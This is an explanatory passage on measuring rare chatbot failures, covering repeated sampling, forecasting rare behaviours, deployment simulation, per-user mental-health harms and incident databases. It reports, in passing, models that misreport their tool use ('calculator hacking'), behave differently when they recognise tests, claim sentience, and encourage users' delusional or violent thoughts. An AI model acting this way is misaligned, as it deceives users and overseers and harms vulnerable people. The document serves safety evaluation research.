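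Concentrated risk weakens tests in a similar way. The chatbot might handle nearly every question safely but always fail on one rare kind, which makes up a millionth of its traffic. An evaluator picks 1,000 real questions at random and asks each one 10,000 times, producing 10 million answers. If none are failures, a careless use of the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 3 million. But the sample contains only 1,000 questions, and the rare kind could make up as much as 0.3% of traffic and still be missing from it. The 10 million answers therefore set no tighter limit on the rare kind's share of traffic than 1,000 would have.

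Repetition also helps find the requests that a model usually, but not always, handles safely. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without using any tricks to get around safety training. When each model answered once, choosing its most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one answer, also at 1.6%, but reached 64% after 10,000. Phi-4 rose from 1% to 27%.

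Those percentages are shares of requests with at least one failure, so they depend heavily on the number of repetitions. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of being counted if it is repeated 10,000 times. The percentages also depend on the automated judge that labelled the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless refusals, 63% of requests would be counted by the same formula, even if the model had never given a harmful answer.

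### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

If a few queries carry most of the risk, a developer can learn more from the riskiest test queries than from the average one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic, presents a forecasting method based on this idea. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a specified behaviour when it answers the query once. A developer who asks the same question 1,000 times and sees the behaviour three times would estimate this probability at 0.3%. Two test queries may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, but if the model did not show the behaviour on the first attempt at either, a count of failures treats them as identical.

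Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk across n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once. The formula is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which allows every query to have its own probability. (Despite its name, it is a probability and not a total amount of harm.)

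Two hypothetical sets of 10,000 queries show why one measure is not enough. In the first, every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The worst-query risk is 0.01%, no query comes near a 50% threshold, and the aggregate risk is 63%. In the second, one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the rest have a probability of zero. The aggregate and worst-query risks are then both 63%, and one query in 10,000 is above the threshold. A developer could deal with the second set by blocking that query, but would have to change the whole model to deal with the first.

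Each measure depends on queries too rare to appear in a small test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score represents the riskiest 1 in 1,000 and the tenth represents the riskiest 1 in 100. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to 1 in 90,000 gives a forecast of the worst query among 90,000. Hydrologists use much the same method to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

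To test the method on misuse, the researchers generated large sets of queries seeking dangerous technical information and ran them on 2024 versions of Claude. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk across 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

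The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of them landed within one order. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

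The method did better on behaviour frequency, where its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude. In most of the misuse tests, the measured behaviour was one exact answer or one telling keyword, because calculating the probability of a fixed string takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers. A smaller experiment did generate the answers, and its forecasts of worst-query risk were more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

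Jones and colleagues are optimistic in suggesting that reaching real deployments takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to the invented chatbot's 2 billion weekly messages would take more than six. They fit the line to ten data points, so a small error in its slope produces a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Real attackers adapt when an approach fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model, so the riskiest messages after release may be of a kind that no test included.

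### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can make its tests more like real traffic by building them from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders label the replies, and the share with a given problem becomes the forecast of that problem's rate after release. After release, the same graders label the model's real replies, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

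This also deals with the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which a larger sample cannot fix. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of bad behaviour, such as harassment and deceiving the user about tools. OpenAI registered its predictions for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in advance. The researchers revised them after the model's release but before looking at the results.

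Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the categories ranged from about one case per 100,000 replies to more than 100. A forecast that only distinguished common problems from rare ones would have a high correlation even if every rate were wrong by a factor of two.

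Predicting change is a harder test. Among problems whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's older method of testing models on prompts that had caused trouble before. The lead is much narrower when smaller changes are included, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that each problem will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, about what chance would produce, but among the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially, it did better in 8. For a routine update, the old model's rate therefore predicts the new one about as well as the simulation does. The simulation is most useful when something has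 changed, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

The method's largest miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2. At the scale of the invented chatbot, that would mean 704,000 cases a week instead of the predicted 34,000. They attribute the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed the most likely cause. Even so, the method would have discovered the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

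Williams and colleagues put the detection limit of their search for new kinds of misbehaviour at 0.00286% of replies. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The limit also relies on their assumption that the audit catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

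Even if the assumption is correct, a new kind of failure could affect 0.00286% of the invented chatbot's 2 billion weekly messages, or about 57,000 answers a week, and the audit would not be expected to detect it. The chatbot's harmful answers occur at a rate of one in a million, so a sample of 700,000 would contain none about half the time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of including it is about 10%.

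The graders also labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so they could not detect an agent that causes damage through a series of steps that each look reasonable, or a harm that builds up in one person over weeks of ordinary conversations. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, one of the 20 categories, the simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies and the graders later found 32.1, but both numbers come from single replies. Checking the forecast against real traffic cannot reveal such missed harms, because the same graders would overlook them both before and after release.

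The sample also left out business customers, developers using the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A failure confined to one of these groups would not appear in the forecast or in the check.

### How bad the failures are

Every calculation so far has treated a failure as something that either happens or doesn't. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) borrows a different approach from earthquake science, where researchers count how many events reach each magnitude. Wang asked 21 open models 10,000 factual questions and had other AI models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented and stated with confidence). A score of 3 means the answer rests on a false central claim, such as the wrong law in reply to a legal question.

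Wang then scaled the results to a million queries. The counts below come from a run of about 4,000 questions per model.

| Errors per million queries | Gemma-3-4B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 387,000 | 587,000 | 586,000 |
| Severity 2 or above | 305,964 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Severity 3 or above | 62,742 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or above | 22,205 | 501 | 752 |
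| Severity 4 | 2,066 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma made a third fewer errors than DeepSeek but about 15 times as many serious ones. Someone who chose between them by error rate would pick the model that misleads people far more often. (On all 10,000 questions, the two models' error rates were much closer, at 56% and 58%.)

Wang's favourite comparison is between DeepSeek and Ministral, which have almost the same error rate, but whose errors become rarer at different rates as severity rises. However, the two models have the same number of errors at severity 3 and above. At 3.5 and above, DeepSeek's rate of 501 per million comes from two answers and Ministral's 752 from three, since each answer in a run of 4,000 adds about 250 per million. The zeros at severity 4 are also uncertain, because by the rule of three, finding no cases in 4,000 questions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 750 per million.

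The severe counts are probably too high. In a pilot check, the AI judges rated about five times as many answers severe as a human rater did. Wang also generated many of the questions to elicit made-up answers, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Forecasting severe errors from minor ones, as is done with earthquakes, mostly failed. Predictions from easy questions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number of severe errors for only 4 of the 21 models and were too low for the other 17.

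Even at a single level of severity, how two models compare can depend on how failure is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models the same 90 risky prompts 100 times each. Two of them, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on a conventional test with three answers per prompt.

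| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Also answers that never clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma often avoided a harmful request without refusing it, while GPT-OSS sometimes produced nonsense. A company worried about dangerous instructions should use the top row. A hospital that needs a coherent reply every time has reason to use the bottom row, where GPT-OSS's lead is much smaller.

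Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of queries to predict failures in deployment, for example 19,504 per 100,000 queries for Gemma on the broadest definition. This would be correct only if users sent nothing but risky prompts. Broadwater also attributes the gap between these rates and the near-perfect conventional scores to repeated sampling, but repetition makes an average more precise without raising it. A prompt should have the same failure rate on average whether it is answered three times or 100 times, so some of the gap must have another cause, possibly the way the two tests were scored.

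### Measuring one-in-a-billion events

Asking a model the same question a billion times to estimate the probability of a very rare output would be slow and expensive, so several research groups have adapted importance sampling, an old technique from statistics. The researcher alters the model so that it fails often, collects the failures, and counts each one less the more the alteration raised its probability. Suppose an altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000, and each is 500 times as likely as in the original model. The 50 answers then count as 0.1 of an answer, so the original model's failure rate is about 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

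Angell and colleagues used this approach to match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

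Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, have estimated the rarest events yet, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their most easily checked events, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. In tests on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare was 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a true rate of one in a billion could be estimated as one in 60 million. The only other model they tested has 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors of commercial systems seldom have.

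Estimates of rare failure rates can be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimation methods on very small models. Those that search for dangerous inputs often found none for the rarest events and returned an estimate of exactly zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Which method ranks best depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises underestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic risks may sensibly prefer a method that errs on the high side, even if it is less accurate on average.

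Most of these methods estimate the risk from one fixed prompt, while a deployment involves billions of different ones. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted techniques from physics and tried them on a tiny story-writing model. They suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation that Jones and colleagues developed. The result would still depend on how well the chosen prompts represent what people will send. The invented chatbot's company would need to know how often the model gives a dangerous dose when someone asks about a particular medicine, and how many of the 100 million users will ask about it.

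## When should harm be counted per person instead of per query?

The invented chatbot's 2,000 harmful answers a week reach only 500 people. Counting answers may be enough if each one causes harm separately, as a wrong dose of medicine does. It is not enough if a few people receive most of the harmful answers, or if harm builds up over many conversations that each look fine. Both problems arise in mental health, where OpenAI has published per-user and per-message figures together.

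### Extremely rare, and over a million a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
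| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit ideation or intent) |

Platformer's newsletter column *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated the numbers of people by multiplying each share by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. OpenAI calls the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare", while Platformer calls the totals "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Both descriptions are fair. Someone who read 1,000 random messages would have a 90% chance of finding none that suggest psychosis or mania, yet about 560,000 people send such messages in a week.

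The three groups add up to almost 3 million people, but some users show more than one sign, so the number of different people could be from 1.2 million to 3 million.

The two suicide figures count different events, so they can't be combined to find the number of messages per affected person. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, as in the invented deployment, 1,000 users send two messages a week that suggest psychosis or mania. These come from an average of 0.7 people, which is about three messages per affected person. The same calculation for suicide gives nearly seven, but that number is meaningless because some of the messages come from people who expressed no plan or intent and so aren't among the 0.15% of users.

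### Distress among users and harm from the system

These figures measure how many users show distress, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. A suicidal person counts the same whether the chatbot directs them to a crisis line or encourages their suicidal thoughts.

Estimating harm would require knowing at least how many of these messages received a bad reply. OpenAI says its update cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but it does not give the starting rate in ordinary use. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met the standard, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

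Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's choice of figures fits that description. The company deserves credit for publishing the prevalence of distress at all, but it reported the improvement in replies as a percentage and left out the number of bad replies.

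Platformer hoped for updated figures within a year, to see whether the changes had made the problems less common. Even a fall in these shares would be hard to interpret, because suicidal users may leave a chatbot that handles them badly and be drawn to one that handles them well.

### Weekly, yearly and lifetime shares

In 2025, 5.3% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted it, according to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance abuse. ChatGPT's much smaller figure of 0.15% isn't directly comparable, because it covers a week rather than a year.

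As with the invented chatbot's 500 affected users, the yearly share depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. It could be from 0.15% to 7.8%, and the American figure for plans falls well inside this range. If 1.8% of users made a plan during the year, and each mentioned it to ChatGPT in about four weeks of that year, the weekly share would be 0.14%. The published figures therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are at higher or lower risk than other people. They are also a weak basis for estimating trends in self-harm, though analysts have used them for that.

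Lifetime shares are higher still. In England, 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, according to Rethink Mental Illness' *Rates of people living with a common mental health condition* (2025). A quarter of adults reported having had such thoughts at some point in their lives, according to the charity Samaritans, which cites the same national survey. The lifetime share is only about four times the yearly one because many people have such thoughts in more than one year.

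The way researchers ask also affects how many people report suicidal thoughts. NHS England notes that people report fewer in face-to-face interviews than when they fill in the answers themselves. Chatbot logs differ from both methods because they contain only what people choose to type.

The comparison does show that a service with 800 million users will have many suicidal users even if it has no effect on them. If its users resembled American adults, about 14 million of them would make a suicide plan in a year.

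### False alarms

OpenAI uses automated classifiers to find these messages and warns that the classifiers also flag some messages by mistake. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that 100 out of a million messages show real signs of psychosis. Even a classifier that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages would show real signs of psychosis, and the measured rate would be about 0.11% instead of the true 0.01%.

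A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of messages flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

(0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

This correction recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000, but it is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the company thinks that rate is 0.0009 when it is really 0.001, its estimate more than doubles. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and it does not say how many false alarms remain in them. If its 0.01% is the share of messages flagged, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000 would account for half of it.

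False alarms distort per-user figures even more, because a single one is enough for a person to be counted. With the classifier above, a user who sends 20 messages a week has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, and a user who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Heavy users would look more troubled than others even if they weren't. A company can limit this by counting only people with several flagged messages, or by measuring what share of each person's messages it flags.

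### A few people with most of the events

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of how emotional use of ChatGPT is spread across people, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They used classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. To find heavy users, they took the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's voice mode on a given day, and repeated this on a rolling basis. They narrowed the group to about 6,000 people who mostly used English.

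Even among these heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this difference. If one user in ten shows a cue in half of their conversations and the other nine never do, the average is 5%, although no user's rate is 5%.

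Emotional cues are not harms, and people who talk to ChatGPT aloud for hours are unusual. A much smaller study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who did report harm, an average of over 20,000 each. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

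Many of these people came from a support group for those who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. So the study can't tell us how common such cases are, but it does show how much one person can go through without visibly affecting a company-wide rate.

A company also has more ways to reduce harm when it is concentrated in fewer people. If the invented chatbot's 2,000 harmful answers went to 2,000 people at random, the main remedy would be a better model. Because they go to 500 people, the company could also watch for a second warning sign from the same account and then offer help from a human.

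### Harm that builds up

Some harms can be seen only across many messages. Suppose a lonely student talks to a chatbot every evening. Every reply is kind and accurate, and a few suggest calling a friend. Six months later, the student has stopped seeing friends. A grader who checked each reply separately would find no failures, no matter how many replies they checked.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* therefore argues that safety assessments should follow how a person's use develops. It describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur without overtly unsafe text. Harm can also build up within one chat. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to simulated users with mental health problems, and concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. Some conversations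 got worse gradually, which a test of the first reply would miss.

Evidence from real people is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial.

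On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and became more dependent on it. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total use, the heaviest users had significant increases in dependence and decreases in socialising. A company that looked only at the average change in loneliness would have missed these changes in the heaviest users.

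The trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the season or the holidays.

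*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides stronger evidence of accumulation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 adults had a single conversation.

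After the month of conversations, people with the warm versions wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than people with the cold ones. After a single conversation, the difference a month later was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. A developer who tested only single conversations would have overestimated how much people like the warm versions and missed the growing desire for AI companionship.

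Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. Compared with cold versions, warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them. Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk (here about 4 percentage points). For people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, the number was 11, which corresponds to a difference of about 9 points.

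Since each person had about 20 conversations, the first result is equivalent to one additional case per 460 conversations. Stating it this way suggests that each conversation carries its own small risk, but if 460 people had one conversation each, there might be no cases at all.

The dependency label comes from trends in questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the four weeks. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that this difference was a missed benefit more than a direct harm, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

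A longer study points to a small decline in well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this sustained use went with lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. However, these indirect effects were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the level of use in the first survey did not directly predict later well-being. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends.

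Benefits can also build up with repeated use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved college students' well-being relative to a group without the app. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that loneliness fell after each daily session over a week, although it also fell over the week in the control group. Current evidence clearly shows that repeated use can increase attachment to a chatbot, but it is much less clear how often this leaves people worse off.

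### Linking conversations to people

To count people, a company has to connect messages to accounts, and these are some of the most private messages that people write. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main study of such risks, avoided doing this. It used AI models to label 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to give users false beliefs, or to lead them to judge or act in ways that do not reflect their own values.

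The most common severe type was distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

Nobody can tell how many people had the 76,000 conversations, which could have come from 76,000 people with one each or 7,600 people with ten each. Counting by conversation does capture some build-up that a per-message rate misses, and most patterns of reality distortion did escalate during the conversation. But a per-conversation count cannot show whether a user returned the next day with stronger beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. They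 think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low, partly because people who later regret following the advice may never come back to say so.

Phang and colleagues instead linked labels to internal user IDs. Software classified the conversations, and the researchers stored the labels but not the text. Per-user measurement therefore doesn't require an employee to read anyone's chats, but it leaves the company with a record of which accounts show signs of loneliness or dependence. A leak of that record would be harmful. A company could reduce this risk by publishing only how many users had one, two to five, or more than five flagged conversations, and then deleting the labels. Per-user counts would still miss people who divide their conversations between several accounts or chatbots.

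### People whom an average hides

A per-user rate is still an average, so it can hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose that 5 million of the invented chatbot's 100 million users are teenagers, and that 250 of the 500 people who receive harmful answers each week are teenagers. The overall rate is 1 in 200,000, but the rate is 1 in 20,000 for teenagers and 1 in 380,000 for adults. If an update then cuts the number of affected adults from 250 to 100 but raises the number of affected teenagers from 250 to 350, the overall rate falls by 10% even though the rate for teenagers rises by 40%.

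Young people are worth looking at separately. SAMHSA reports that 10.3% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, almost twice the adult share, and 2.9% attempted suicide. More than 1 in 10 American adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice, including about 1 in 5 of those aged 18 to 21, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025).

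Estimates of the harm to teenagers vary widely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what teenagers remember and what they regard as encouragement, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly shares. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap between OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages and Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions. They suggest that such figures may reflect different definitions rather than conflicting measurements of the same thing. The units also differ, since OpenAI's figure is a share of messages in a week and Common Sense Media's is the share of teenagers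 who have ever used a companion.

Companies often lack the information to compare groups of users. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT does not collect details such as its users' gender. Researchers can get this information by surveying people who also share their chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) groups users of companion apps by demographics and by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, then checks whether the chatbots respond differently to each group.

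The topic of conversation is easier to measure. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though no one was safer.

### What per-query rates do better

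A per-query measurement needs only a message and a reply. It doesn't require knowing who wrote the message or following that person for months, so a developer can compare two models before releasing either. The surveys by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, were a year apart on average, long enough for a company to have replaced its model.

The reply is also what a developer can fix most directly. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies to conversations about serious mental health problems. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a single reply can be hard to judge, but the comparison still gave engineers results they could act on. A per-user rate is less useful for improving replies because it also rises when people send more messages.

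For a wrong dose of medicine, the per-query rate is usually the best way to tell whether a new model is an improvement. For dependence or delusions, a developer also needs to know what happens to the same person over time. Tests with long conversations provide some of this information. OpenAI estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Such a test can detect safeguards that weaken as a chat goes on, but not what happens to someone who starts a new chat every night for six months.

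## Are incidents rising because AI is more dangerous or because more people use it?

Only the company that runs a chatbot can count its harmful answers directly. Outsiders depend mostly on incident databases, which collect public reports of harm from AI and are growing fast. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026. Wider use probably explains much of this growth, but driverless cars are the only AI systems with exposure data good enough to test that explanation.

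### How a harm becomes an entry in a database

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which someone implicates an AI system. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that incidents had from 1 to 58 reports each, and that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds. The founders modeled the database on aviation's accident databases, but most AI incidents are covered only by journalists, without the professional investigators who examine air accidents.

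The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Some of the difference comes from double counting, because the monitor processes news in four-day windows. A report of a death and an article a month later about the resulting lawsuit can become two incidents.

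The choice of database can change an incident count far more than a year's change in safety would. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

A harm has to get through several filters before it appears in either. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell somebody who publishes it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. The number of entries is therefore the product of three things:

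recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the invented chatbot's harmful answers ends up in a database. The first version's 104,000 harmful answers a year would produce about 10 entries. The second version receives three times as many messages and is half as likely to give a harmful answer, so it would give 156,000 a year. If a widely reported lawsuit also made journalists twice as likely to cover such cases, the database would gain about 31 entries. Recorded incidents would triple even though each answer was half as likely to be harmful.

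### Crashes per million miles

Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the missing denominator is largely not a problem, because crashes can be counted per mile driven. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

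| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over that distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the benchmark. They were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with a predicted 58.

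Waymo had already reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million miles. Its mileage has since grown by more than half, so its number of injury crashes has probably grown by about as much. Someone who counted only the crashes would think the cars were getting worse.

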